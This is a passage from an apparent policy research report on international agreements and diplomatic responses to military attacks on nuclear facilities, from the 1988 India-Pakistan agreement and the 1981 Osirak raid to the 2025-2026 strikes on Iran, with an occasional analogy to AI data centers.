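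India and Pakistan have probably held back from attacking each other's nuclear installations because each has valuable sites within the other's reach. The agreement has made this restraint easier to maintain by giving both governments a routine way to confirm it. If this is right, a similar agreement between rivals would be much weaker if only one of them had valuable sites within the other's reach.

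### Proposals to change it

In 1994 and again in 1998, India proposed that the two countries also agree not to attack cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused. Its conventional forces are much weaker than India's, and it relies partly on the threat of nuclear retaliation against such targets to deter an invasion. In 1994 Pakistan offered to consider the idea if India also pulled back troops, long-range artillery, missiles and some aircraft, but India was not interested.

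Dalton proposes adding large dams to the agreement, since destroying them could also be catastrophic. By the definition he uses, India has 5,102 and Pakistan has 163, so he suggests that each list the same number, perhaps 50 or 75. He also proposes that the two governments warn each other of terrorist threats to the listed sites. A reply in South Asian Voices objects that neither government trusts the other enough to share such intelligence, and that a failed attempt to improve the agreement could damage the part that works. Agreeing on dams looks even harder now that India has suspended the water treaty.

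Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, also advise caution, since they think the agreement has lasted partly because it requires so little. Mehmood would leave the text unchanged but supplement it with a joint commission to settle questions such as the status of unlisted and unfinished sites, and an agreement, or at least an informal understanding, that the ban extends to disruptive cyberattacks. These seem the most realistic of the proposals, because neither would require Pakistan to give up a threat it relies on or either country to reveal a hidden site. But the two governments recognized the need for a consultative body in 1999 and still have not created one.

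### The African clause

The closest parallel to the 1988 agreement is Article 11 of the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Each party promises not to take any action aimed at an armed attack on a nuclear installation in the zone, whether "by conventional or other means", and not to help or encourage anyone else to do so. Like the agreement between India and Pakistan, the article has no exception for military necessity. Akhtar and Neog note that the treaty's definition of an installation is similarly broad, covering any location with nuclear material or significant quantities of radioactive material.

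Article 11 prohibits armed attack, while the 1988 agreement prohibits any action aimed at causing damage, so Article 11 may not cover covert sabotage by an insider. It also doesn't require an annual list of the installations' coordinates. But the African treaty bars its members from having nuclear weapons, so they avoid the problem of hidden warhead stores.

Article 11 has not been tested as severely as the India-Pakistan agreement was in 1998 and 2025. It applies only among its African parties, so a country outside Africa could bomb an African reactor without breaching it. Mayhew suggests that nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties could add protocols in which outside states promise not to target nuclear facilities in the zone. He considers such changes comparatively easy to achieve, though a protocol would protect a reactor only from the governments that signed it.

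## Why were some attacks on nuclear sites condemned and others ignored between 1980 and 2007?

Outside South Asia, four states bombed nuclear sites between 1980 and 2007. The UN Security Council and the IAEA condemned only one of these attacks, Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

Governments probably reacted so strongly to Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981 because Israel had attacked an inspected site in a country it was not fighting at the time, and because Iraq had enough allies to keep the issue under discussion. When the United States destroyed two working research reactors in Iraq ten years later, the IAEA's Board did not even discuss it. Fear of radiation does not explain this difference, because Osirak was not yet operating when Israel bombed it.

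| Attack | Target | Operating? | Under safeguards? | Attacker's justification | Victim's diplomacy | Formal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1980 | Tuwaitha research centre in Iraq, including Osirak | Osirak was not | Yes | Unclear | Silence | None |
| Israel, 1981 | Osirak | No | Yes | Self-defence against a future bomb | Long campaign at the UN and IAEA | Condemnation by both; IAEA aid to Israel stopped |
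| Iraq, 1984–88 | Bushehr power reactors in Iran | No | Iran had accepted safeguards | Little offered | Repeated appeals | No condemnation of Iraq |
| United States, 1991 and 1993 | Tuwaitha and other Iraqi sites | Two research reactors were (1991) | Tuwaitha was | UN mandate to free Kuwait (1991) | Silence (1991) | No discussion by the IAEA Board (1991) |
| Israel, 2007 | Al-Kibar reactor in Syria | No | No, Syria had hidden it | None at first | Vague protest that hid the target | No condemnation of Israel |

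### Two raids on the same reactor

On 30 September 1980, in the first days of the Iran–Iraq war, four Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha. They damaged laboratories and cooling pipes and did minor damage to Osirak. The pilots may have seen an opportunity on their way home from another raid. The IAEA did not condemn the attack, and Iraq did not raise it in any international forum that year, perhaps because a complaint would have drawn attention to its own invasion of Iran.

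Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that the reactor was about to start up and would produce nuclear weapons for use against Israel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the timing by saying that bombing the reactor after it started would have "blanketed Baghdad with radiation". More than twenty governments wrote to the Security Council to express regret or concern. Within two weeks of the attack, both the IAEA's Board and the Council had condemned Israel.

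Both raids hit the same target, and Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. But Israel destroyed the reactor, while Iran barely damaged it. Israel was also not a party to the Iran-Iraq war, so it could not present its raid as part of that war. And this time Iraq complained, in almost every forum open to it.

### What the condemnation of Israel amounted to

In *Resolution 487* (1981), the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, and so rejected Israel's claim of self-defence. It called on Israel to refrain from such attacks and to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards, and it considered Iraq entitled to redress. But it set no deadline and imposed no sanctions. In 1990 the IAEA General Conference was still calling on Israel to open all its nuclear sites to inspection.

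The General Conference cannot bind governments, but it controls the agency's own programmes. In September 1981, its Resolution 381, the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981), immediately stopped all technical assistance to Israel. The Conference also decided that if Israel had not complied with Resolution 487 a year later, it would consider suspending Israel's membership rights.

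Israel did not comply, but the vote to suspend it failed in September 1982. Mayhew notes that suspension required a two-thirds majority. The United States had warned that it might review its policy towards the agency if the vote passed, and several European governments opposed the motion or abstained. The conference then rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials for that session, but Israel remained a member of the agency.

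The IAEA's conference threatened milder penalties in Resolution 409, *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor* (1983). The agency would withhold research contracts, buy nothing from Israel and hold no scientific meetings there unless Israel withdrew its threat to attack again.

In September 1985, Israel's representative promised the IAEA conference that Israel would not attack or threaten "any nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes", in Iraq or anywhere else. The conference recorded this as a commitment in Resolution 443, *Consequences of the Israeli Military Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Reactor*. But later that year, in *Resolution 40/6*, the UN General Assembly said that Israel had not yet committed itself and complained that it would not clearly accept the usual criteria for a peaceful facility.

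The Assembly's position had merit, because Israel's promise left it free to decide for itself which reactors were peaceful. Israel had conceded only that safeguards provide "evidence" of peaceful operation, and it had bombed Osirak despite such evidence.

Mayhew counts five General Conference resolutions on attacks, the last in 2009, though the 2009 text is a decision, not a resolution. The agency's documents show at least eight resolutions between 1981 and 1990: 381, 407, 409, 425, 443, 444, 475 and 533. Mayhew leaves out 425, 443 and 475. The omissions matter because Resolution 425, adopted in 1984, demanded the promise that Israel made in 1985, and Resolution 443 recorded that promise.

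### Two reasons for protection that do not depend on radiation

Begin's point about timing would have been a good defence if radiation were the only reason to protect nuclear sites. But in 1981 the Security Council and the IAEA relied mainly on two other reasons, which are also the ones most worth examining for data centers.

One reason is that attacking an inspected site undermines inspection. Iraq had joined the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), and the IAEA had testified that safeguards were working there. Israel, which had not joined, acted on its own judgement rather than the IAEA's. The Council therefore called the raid a serious threat to "the entire safeguards regime", and the General Conference called it an attack on the agency itself. Such attacks give governments an incentive to hide their facilities, which Hendrix warns about.

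Bombing can also interrupt inspection directly. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ambassador to the IAEA said his government would not report on its safeguarded nuclear material while the air attacks continued. The agency had tried and failed to find out what had happened to the material.

This reason depends on how reliable the inspections are. Throughout the 1980s the conference reaffirmed that safeguards were a reliable way to verify peaceful use. But after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while the IAEA checked its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement with stronger powers to detect hidden facilities. An attacker can still argue that a clean inspection record covers only what inspectors have been able to see.

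The other reason is that states have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which Article IV of the NPT recognizes. This right is part of what the treaty offers states in return for giving up nuclear weapons, so bombing a peaceful reactor undercuts the bargain. In Resolution 487, the Council affirmed the right for Iraq and all other states, "especially the developing countries". The IAEA conference added in Resolution 444 of 1985, *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks*, that states developing nuclear energy need assurances against attack.

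Unlike Article 56, the right to peaceful nuclear energy can protect a half-built reactor with no fuel inside. But it does not settle whether a reactor is peaceful, which was the point in dispute over Osirak.

The resolutions did mention radiation. In Resolution 409, the conference warned that an attack on a civilian installation could be "tantamount to an attack by nuclear weapons". The year after the Chernobyl accident, it based Resolution 475, the IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Against Armed Attacks* (1987), on the danger of a radioactive release that crosses borders. The conference had wanted a ban covering all peaceful installations in Resolutions 407 and 444, but it now asked for a ban only on attacks on installations "from which such releases could occur". A ban justified by radiation is easier to defend to neighbouring countries but protects fewer sites.

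### Iran's appeals over Bushehr

Iraq protested loudly in 1981, but Iran's experience shows that protest did not guarantee condemnation. Iraq bombed the unfinished power reactors at Bushehr at least seven times between March 1984 and July 1988 and wrecked much of the plant. Iran complained repeatedly to the UN and the IAEA, and warned that radioactive material might escape. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied that the nuclear material there was not "a significant hazard to the public". The Security Council called for a ceasefire in the wider war but did not condemn the raids.

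Iraq had bombed Bushehr three times by September 1985, when the General Conference adopted Resolutions 443 and 444. Resolution 443 dealt at length with Israel's 1981 raid, but neither resolution mentioned Bushehr. At the NPT review conference that year, Iraq proposed a text condemning Israel, and Iran proposed changes to cover the attacks on its reactors. Neither proposal won consensus, so the conference attached both to its final document as statements.

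Iran was a member of the NPT, so the arguments about inspection and peaceful energy applied to Bushehr too, but Iran lacked support. Arab governments had backed Iraq's campaign against Israel, and Iraqi diplomats kept attention on Osirak while playing down their own country's raids. Other governments also cared more about ending the war than about one target in it.

The two countries argued again in 1990 about which sites should be covered, when Iran proposed a resolution protecting nuclear facilities "in operation or under construction". Iraq voted for it, but its delegate objected that a site under construction is not a "nuclear facility" as the term is used in safeguards. That reading would have excluded the reactors Iraq had bombed at Bushehr.

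### The vote of 1990 and the bombing of 1991

Iran's proposal became Resolution 533, in which the General Conference recognized that an armed attack on a safeguarded facility would create a situation in which the Security Council "would have to act immediately". The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990) shows that many members did not support the resolution, which passed by 46 votes to 7, with 28 abstentions.

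The American delegate, Richard Kennedy, called the subject entirely inappropriate for the conference. He also rejected any "prejudgement" about which acts violate the UN Charter or international law. The conference had made such a judgement in Resolution 444, when it declared that any armed attack on a peaceful facility violates the Charter's principles. In 1990 the conference quoted that sentence in the preamble but did not declare it again.

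India wanted to replace "safeguarded" with "peaceful", because radiation released from an uninspected site is just as dangerous. Egypt replied that all non-military sites were supposed to be under safeguards. India lost by 55 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Pakistan voted with India, which fits the agreement the two countries had signed two years earlier, which also protects uninspected sites. Concern about radiation favoured India's wording, but a government that wanted to reward inspection had good reason to prefer "safeguarded".

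The United States began bombing Iraq's nuclear sites four months later, in January 1991. It hit the reactors at Tuwaitha and enrichment sites elsewhere. American officials justified the strikes by citing the Security Council's authorization to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but did not explain how destroying reactors would help. They also said that the United States had "made no commitments" to refrain from attacking nuclear facilities.

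Nobody is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA, and Iraq was slow to confirm what had been hit. Blix raised the bombing with the Board in February. Six months later he reported, in the IAEA's *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991), that the Board had not discussed it then and had not since considered it in the light of Resolution 533. The Security Council, which was supposed to "act immediately", had authorized the war, and the United States, which was doing the bombing, had a veto there. The United States attacked several Iraqi nuclear sites again in January 1993.

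The same report describes the agency reacting much more quickly to a threat against the Krško nuclear power plant in Yugoslavia. In July 1991, as fighting broke out in the country, the agency's acting head wrote to Yugoslavia's president asking him to confirm that the plant was safe, and received a reply within four days. Destroying Krško could have contaminated neighbouring countries, and asking Yugoslavia for assurances did not mean confronting the United States. The risk of radiation could therefore prompt the agency to act, though it does not explain why governments condemned the raid on Osirak.

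### Silence over al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. US intelligence officials said the following April that it had been a reactor for producing plutonium, built with North Korean help and not yet fuelled. Syria had not declared it to the IAEA.

Israel at first refused to comment. Syria wrote to the UN to protest that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but claimed they had caused no damage. It did not name the target or ask for a Security Council meeting, and it cleared the ruins and built on the site. Syria could hardly have complained of an attack on a peaceful reactor without admitting it had hidden one from inspectors.

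Only Iran, Russia and North Korea publicly criticized Israel in the first days. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, later criticized Israel for bypassing inspection and the United States for withholding its intelligence. He said he was "horrified" by how little protest there had been. The Security Council met to discuss nonproliferation the day after the American briefing but did not mention the attack.

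Two years after the raid, the IAEA General Conference returned to the subject in a single-paragraph decision, *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (Decision 13, 2009). The Conference noted Resolutions 444 and 533 and recorded that "a thorough discussion" had taken place. The decision does not name Israel or Syria or repeat the earlier calls for a treaty.

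According to Mayhew, NPT members last agreed on explicit language about prohibiting attacks at their 2010 review conference. They called for adherence to the 2009 decision, even though it contains no instructions. Mayhew adds that later drafts warned about the risks of attacking nuclear facilities without implying that attacks were prohibited.

### Do powerful states keep the rules weak on purpose?

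Castelli argues that influential states resist a general ban so that they can still use force against weapons programmes. If so, the weak rules are a deliberate part of the nonproliferation regime. Castelli also thinks other governments came to see such attacks less negatively after the 1980s.

The response to Israel's 1981 attack seems to count against this argument. Israel said it had stopped a hostile state from getting the bomb, but every member of the Security Council, including the United States, still condemned the attack. The Reagan administration also delayed delivery of four fighter jets to Israel.

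But a state can condemn one attack without accepting a rule against all of them. In 1982 the American delegate asked the UN General Assembly to state that an attack on a peaceful installation "in violation of the Charter" threatens the IAEA's work. That wording would have allowed for attacks that the United States considered lawful. The passage the Assembly adopted, as Resolution 409 quotes it, refers to "any other attack" on nuclear facilities, without mentioning the Charter. The American proposal and Kennedy's speech in 1990 are good evidence that the United States wanted to judge each case for itself.

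The failed vote to suspend Israel is weaker evidence. The United States had reason to protect an ally, whatever it thought about bombing reactors. It also disliked suspending members in general. At the same meeting in 1990, it opposed a resolution that moved towards suspending South Africa, which had not attacked a reactor, because it wanted every country with a nuclear programme to take part in the agency. Most Western European governments voted the same way.

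The powerful states did not vote as a bloc either. The Soviet Union and China voted for Resolution 533, France joined the United States in voting against it, and Britain abstained. Argentina and Brazil also voted against it, but both had supported India's attempt to protect more sites. Castelli's argument also does little to explain the silence over the raids on Bushehr, since governments had more obvious reasons to ignore them than a wish to keep the option of using force against proliferation.

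The argument therefore explains the missing treaty more convincingly than the uneven condemnation. American policy was fairly consistent, in that the United States would criticize a particular attack but would not give up the option to make one. It is less clear whether the stigma itself faded after 1981. Al-Kibar was a secret reactor and Syria barely protested its bombing, so the silence in 2007 does not show how governments would have reacted to another attack like the one on Osirak. A closer test came in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed inspected sites in Iran and the Iranian government protested.

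## Why did talks on a treaty banning attacks on nuclear facilities fail?

From 1980 to 1992, diplomats in Geneva discussed a treaty to ban attacks on nuclear facilities. They never agreed on which facilities it should protect, and no major power wanted a ban enough to push the others into a compromise.

The talks took place in the 40-member Committee on Disarmament, which became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984. It decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

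### A ban on weapons that nobody had

In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint outline of a treaty against radiological weapons, which harm people by spreading radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979), the American delegate gives the examples of scattering material from spent reactor fuel over land to make it impassable, or over a town to kill people or drive them out.

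The outline would have banned states from developing, making, stockpiling or using such weapons. It defined them as devices or materials "specifically designed" to cause harm by spreading radioactivity, and excluded nuclear bombs. A separate paragraph would have banned deliberately spreading any other radioactive material to cause destruction, damage or injury.

According to Horibe's *Multilateral Negotiations on a Treaty for the Prohibition of Armed Attacks* (2023), a history based on the conference's papers, no state had radiological weapons or planned to build them. The superpowers hoped to prevent any state from doing so as nuclear power spread, but other governments had little enthusiasm. Japan thought nuclear disarmament was far more urgent, since the two superpowers together had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons.

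Sweden thought the outline missed the real danger, which was that an enemy could contaminate a country without a special weapon by bombing one of its reactors. In June 1980, a year before Israel bombed Osirak, Sweden proposed that the paragraph on deliberate spreading explicitly mention attacks on nuclear installations. It did not think Protocol I was enough. The Federal Republic of Germany's *Issues Relating to a Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982) summarizes Sweden's two complaints, that Protocol I covers only power stations and that it sometimes lets military needs override humanitarian ones.

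The raid on Osirak won Sweden more support, especially among neutral and non-aligned countries, which argued that a treaty limited to weapons nobody had or wanted would be empty. But the raid released no radiation, so it was not the sort of disaster Sweden had warned about. Some governments now wanted a treaty to prevent a large radioactive release, and others wanted one to prevent another raid like the one on Osirak.

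### One treaty or two?

Belgium had joined Sweden in raising the problem but opposed solving it in the radiological weapons treaty. It argued that the addition would change the treaty's scope and create new legal and verification problems, so attacks on nuclear facilities needed a separate convention. The United States, the Soviet Union and most of their allies also wanted to keep the subjects apart, because they hoped to finish the weapons treaty quickly. Some allies thought a disarmament body should not discuss attacks at all, since the law of war already dealt with them.

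West Germany gave the best argument for negotiating a ban on attacks separately from the treaty on radiological weapons. A radiological weapon is built to do harm, whereas a power plant becomes harmful only when someone destroys it. Bombing a plant is therefore more like bombing a dam than like using a new kind of weapon. West Germany suggested that the weapons treaty include a promise to start negotiations on attacks as soon as possible.

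Japan, which had 26 nuclear power plants to protect, proposed a compromise in September 1982. The ban on attacks would go in an optional protocol, so that states could join the radiological weapons treaty without accepting it. A correction to Japan's *Prohibition of Attacks Against Nuclear Facilities* (1982) added that this did not rule out a separate treaty. But the Committee on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on Radiological Weapons* (1982) acknowledges that the dispute had already threatened to deadlock the whole negotiation.

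In 1983 the members set the question aside and split into two groups for a year. An American chaired the group on radiological weapons, and a Soviet diplomat chaired the group on attacks on nuclear facilities. In 1984 Sweden proposed a single ban on releasing radioactive material for hostile purposes, whether from a purpose-built weapon or a bombed reactor. Many non-aligned states liked the idea, but the United States objected that it merely joined the two subjects together again. The conference had no separate group on attacks from 1984 to 1986. It created one again in 1987, and the group met every year until 1992.

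### Any attack, or only one meant to spread radiation?

The Netherlands wanted to distinguish attacks meant to use radiation as a weapon from attacks with other aims. It thought, for example, that an army could legitimately capture a nuclear plant to stop it producing electricity. This distinction fitted the original purpose of the talks, but a test of intent would have been easy to evade. An attacker could always claim that it only wanted to cut off the electricity, and people living downwind would be no safer.

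The group on attacks later drafted a definition that did not depend on intent. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of Contact Group B* (1990) defines an attack as any act by a state that "is designed to cause or causes, directly or indirectly," damage to a nuclear facility, disruption of its operation, or injury to its staff. This definition would cover the capture of a working plant if the soldiers interfered with how it ran, and probably a cyberattack too.

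However, the same document has three competing versions of the main ban. Each state would promise one of the following:

- never to attack the facilities covered by the treaty
- never to attack, or threaten to attack, any nuclear facility
- never to release and spread radioactive substances by attacking the facilities covered by the treaty

The last version would allow a state to bomb a reactor as long as nothing escaped.

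### Civilian sites, inspected sites or all sites?

Pakistan and most developing countries wanted the ban to cover military as well as civilian facilities. They feared that a treaty protecting only some sites would seem to permit attacks on the rest. Pakistan had an interest in this argument because it feared a raid on Kahuta, but the argument does not depend on Pakistan's motives. In 1990 one delegation suggested that listing criteria for protected facilities was incompatible with the UN Charter, presumably because the Charter already prohibits aggression against any site.

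Sweden and the Netherlands replied that protecting every site would give a kind of approval to nuclear weapons programmes outside the Nonproliferation Treaty. Japan responded by proposing to protect only facilities under IAEA safeguards, which would let an independent body decide which sites qualified.

This would have suited governments that already accepted inspections on all their nuclear activities, but it offered much less to India, Pakistan and Israel, which did not. By 1990 the draft had one clause making safeguards the test of whether a facility was peaceful and another declaring them of "no relevance". One delegation also pointed out that safeguards show only that nuclear material remains in peaceful use, not that the whole facility is peaceful.

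*New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) lists five proposals that the group considered in 1983, including a ban that would protect all facilities in developing countries without nuclear weapons. Members did agree to leave out submarines, spacecraft and other nuclear-powered weapons systems.

### How dangerous must a facility be?

Because the conference was meant to work on weapons of mass destruction, many governments wanted to protect only sites whose destruction could cause harm on that scale. This meant deciding which types and sizes of facility were dangerous enough to qualify.

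The 1990 draft proposed that a protected facility must stand permanently on land and meet one of these thresholds, with the alternative figures still in dispute:

| Facility | Minimum size | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | More than 1 megawatt of heat | More than 10 megawatts |
| Spent-fuel store, reprocessing plant or waste deposit | More than 10¹⁷ becquerels of radioactive material | More than 10¹⁸ becquerels |

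A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The draft also set a threshold for installations with powerful sources of gamma radiation. The choice between a 1-megawatt and a 10-megawatt threshold mattered only for research reactors, because a large power reactor produces thousands of megawatts of heat. The main list did not include enrichment plants, though a footnote records a suggestion to add them.

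To be covered, a reactor also had to have started a chain reaction at least once. This condition makes sense if the aim is to prevent contamination, since a reactor that has never run contains little that could spread. But it would have excluded Osirak in 1981 and the Bushehr reactors that Iraq bombed later in the decade. A state could have joined the treaty and still destroyed a rival's reactor just before it started up, as Israel had destroyed Osirak.

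The mass-destruction test also had a technical problem. The Federal Republic of Germany noted that safety standards varied greatly between countries and even within them, so the same bomb might cause a disaster at one reactor and no leak at another. Western reactors generally had strong concrete containment buildings, while many Soviet-designed ones did not. Horibe infers that Western governments would have disliked a treaty that based protection on the likely release of radioactive material, because their better-built plants could have received less protection.

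The draft did include practical procedures that the agreement between India and Pakistan lacks. The UN Secretary-General would have kept a register of protected sites and their exact locations, and checked the entries against IAEA documents or by sending experts. After a complaint, a fact-finding mission would have visited the site. Under one version of the text, only registered facilities would have been protected, so a government would have had to choose between hiding a site and protecting it.

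### Did some states want to keep the option to strike?

The American position lends some support to Castelli's argument that influential states resist a ban so that they can still bomb weapons programmes. In 1983 the United States said that the conference should keep discussing attacks, whatever view the United States itself finally took. In 1989 it still had not decided that any new legal measure was necessary, and it voted against an Iraqi resolution on the subject at the UN. In January 1991, while the talks were still under way, it bombed Iraq's reactors.

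Horibe writes that no member denied the need for stronger international norms. This is a generous reading, since the 1990 draft explicitly did not commit members to the view that nuclear facilities needed more legal protection. Under the consensus rule, a government that disliked the idea could let the discussion continue without having to reject it.

But the wish to keep bombing as an option cannot fully explain the failure. Sweden and the Netherlands had no apparent plans to bomb nuclear sites, and they opposed protecting every site because they worried about proliferation. The narrowest version of the ban also failed, though it would have barely restricted a potential attacker. So did the original treaty on radiological weapons, which would not have restricted attacks on reactors at all. According to Zaleski, that text was at an advanced stage by 1992, but negotiators still had not agreed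 on its scope and definitions.

The talks probably failed because states could not agree on which facilities to protect. This was hard to settle partly because the United States was unwilling to give up the option to strike possible weapons plants. A ban would have had to cover those plants to reassure Pakistan, and a narrower one might have left Pakistan worse off than no ban at all. The argument over whether to have one treaty or two wasted several years, but it cannot have been the main obstacle, because the group on attacks worked separately for six years after 1987 and still could not agree on what to protect.

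The talks ended for lack of interest. The conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and wanted to make room for its next big negotiation, which became the nuclear test ban, so it did not re-create the committee on radiological weapons in 1993. The subject has never entirely left the agenda. Records of the Conference on Disarmament (2026) show that a subsidiary body was still responsible for it in 2022, but negotiations have not resumed.

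### Attempts to revive the idea

Germany tried to revive discussion of radiological weapons in 2002, when governments were worried that terrorists might build a "dirty bomb" to scatter radioactive material. It proposed starting afresh rather than continuing the 1992 work, but nothing followed.

Russia's seizure of Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2022 renewed attention to attacks on nuclear facilities. That year the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo urged Japan to lead an effort to fix shortcomings in the existing conventions. In a follow-up, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2023) proposed that Japan bring governments together to discuss protecting these facilities in wartime, including a re-examination of Protocol I.

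In 2025 Mayhew set out several ways to strengthen the law:

- **A fourth protocol to the Geneva Conventions:** It could protect all peaceful nuclear facilities and define what makes a facility peaceful. It could also regulate cyberattacks, military occupation and the use of nuclear plants as bases.
- **A new convention:** States could turn the IAEA's guidance on nuclear safety and security in wartime into binding rules, or start again from the old Geneva drafts.
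- **A code of conduct:** This would not be binding, but it would be easier to negotiate, and the process might show where governments actually agree.
- **A political pledge:** Members of the amended convention on physical protection could promise at their next conference not to target peaceful nuclear facilities.

Mayhew doubts that governments could agree on any binding global text while relations between the major powers are so bad. Disagreement over cyberattacks alone might stall a new protocol. Many governments also regard nuclear security as their own business and resist binding rules on it. He suggests governments may prefer to improve compliance with the two existing protocols.

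Onderco and Egger worried that new rules could be counterproductive. Reopening Protocol I would also give governments that dislike Article 56 a chance to weaken it. An agreement covering only the sites outside Article 56 would avoid that risk, but the Geneva talks broke down over those sites. Anyone drafting a rule for AI data centers would face a similar argument about which ones count as peaceful.

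Horibe recommends starting with a group of like-minded states, or with regional and bilateral agreements, because the Conference on Disarmament has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. She also cites Ryukichi Imai, who represented Japan in the talks. Imai wrote in 1987 that it was important to establish the ban as an internationally recognized principle, but that negotiators needed to understand how quickly the legal and technical details would become unmanageable.

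A short statement of principle would avoid most of the disputes that made the Geneva talks fail, but each government could interpret the principle for itself, as Israel did with its 1985 promise not to attack "peaceful" facilities.

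## Did the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 break the norm?

Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran in June 2025, and again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026. Most of the sites were under IAEA safeguards, yet neither the Security Council nor the IAEA condemned the attacks. This badly damaged the idea that inspection protects a site from attack. The narrower expectation that nobody bombs a working power reactor has survived, although several projectiles landed dangerously close to Iran's only working power reactor.

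### The sites they attacked

Israel started bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants, as Murphy reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Most of the dates below come from the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* (2026).

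| Site | What it does | Under safeguards? | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Enriches uranium | Yes | June 2025; early March and 21 March 2026 |
| Fordow | Enriches uranium | Yes | June 2025 |
| Isfahan | Converts uranium and makes reactor fuel | Yes | June 2025 |
| Khondab, near Arak | Made heavy water, which some reactors need | Held no declared nuclear material | June 2025; 27 March 2026 |
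| Ardakan | Concentrates natural uranium | Not fully, since full safeguards begin at a later stage | 27 March 2026 |
| Bushehr | Generates electricity | Yes | Projectiles on or near the grounds, March and April 2026 |

Israel claimed responsibility for the strikes of 27 March, according to *Iran Says Nuclear Facilities Have Been Targeted* (Amiri, Gambrell and Toropin, 2026). Israel denied bombing Natanz on 21 March, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that an Israeli broadcaster attributed that attack to the United States.

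Iran's count is higher. In June 2026 its delegation told a special meeting of the IAEA Board that the United States and Israel had carried out 17 waves of strikes on safeguarded sites, according to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, later accused the United States of bombing such sites again that summer, after breaking a memorandum signed in June.

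### Near misses at Bushehr and Dimona

The Bushehr reactor itself escaped damage. On 17 March 2026 a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres away from it (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). A week later Iran told the IAEA that another had "hit the premises" (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges ‘maximum restraint’ after Iran says strike hit Bushehr*, 2026). On 4 April, in the fourth incident, a fragment killed a guard and the blast affected a building on the site. The IAEA then confirmed from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 metres from the site's perimeter (Reuters, 2026).

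A strike can endanger a reactor without hitting it because, as Hendrix points out in Diplomatic Courier, a plant's safety also depends on auxiliary buildings, power supplies, communications and trained staff. Article 56 restricts attacks near a plant for this reason, but it did not bind Iran, Israel or the United States. The conflict that put Bushehr at risk also endangered the Barakah power plant in the United Arab Emirates when a drone struck close to it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern after drone strike close to Barakah nuclear power plant*.

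Iran also fired at the area around an Israeli nuclear site. On 21 March, hours after the strike on Natanz, its missiles hit Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near Israel's main nuclear research centre. Iran called the attack on Dimona retaliation for Natanz (Al-Monitor, 2026). Fortune (2026) described this as the first time in the fighting that anyone had targeted the centre. But Dimona is about 13 kilometres from the centre, and the IAEA had no indication that the centre was damaged (L'Orient Today, 2026). Iran may have aimed at the centre and missed, or it may have wanted to show that its missiles could reach it.

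Pakistan's threat against Mumbai in 1983 may have helped to deter India. Israel was not deterred when Iranian missiles hit Dimona, and it bombed Khondab and Ardakan six days later.

### How the attackers justified the strikes

Israel said in June 2025 that it could not let Iran develop nuclear weapons and feared Iran was close to having them. Howard Solomon, the acting American representative to the IAEA, later said the "grave and growing threat" from Iran's enrichment programme had required "strong and decisive action". Both statements appear in Ynet's *Iran pulls resolution banning strikes on nuclear sites after US push*. Vice President JD Vance called the American strikes "very narrowly tailored" to destroying Fordow and dismantling Iran's alleged weapons programme.

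These arguments were better supported than Israel's case against Osirak in 1981. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA Board had also just found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. In 1981, by contrast, the agency had vouched for safeguards in Iraq.

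But Grossi said there was no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, so the attackers were again acting on a prediction that it would. A breach of safeguards also does not entitle other states to use force. The agency's statute requires the Board to report the breach to the Security Council, which can then decide what to do.

According to a Russian statement published by Iran Watch, the United States also said in an unofficial paper circulated at the IAEA in September 2025 that the agency's statute does not prohibit strikes on nuclear installations. If Russia described the paper accurately, the paper contradicted the General Conference's declaration in Resolution 444.

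### Why nobody condemned them

By September 2025 the Security Council and the IAEA Board had each held two special meetings on the attacks without condemning them. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, blamed American pressure. In a speech reported by Nuclear Engineering International, he asked, "what are safeguards worth if safeguarded nuclear facilities can be bombed with impunity?"

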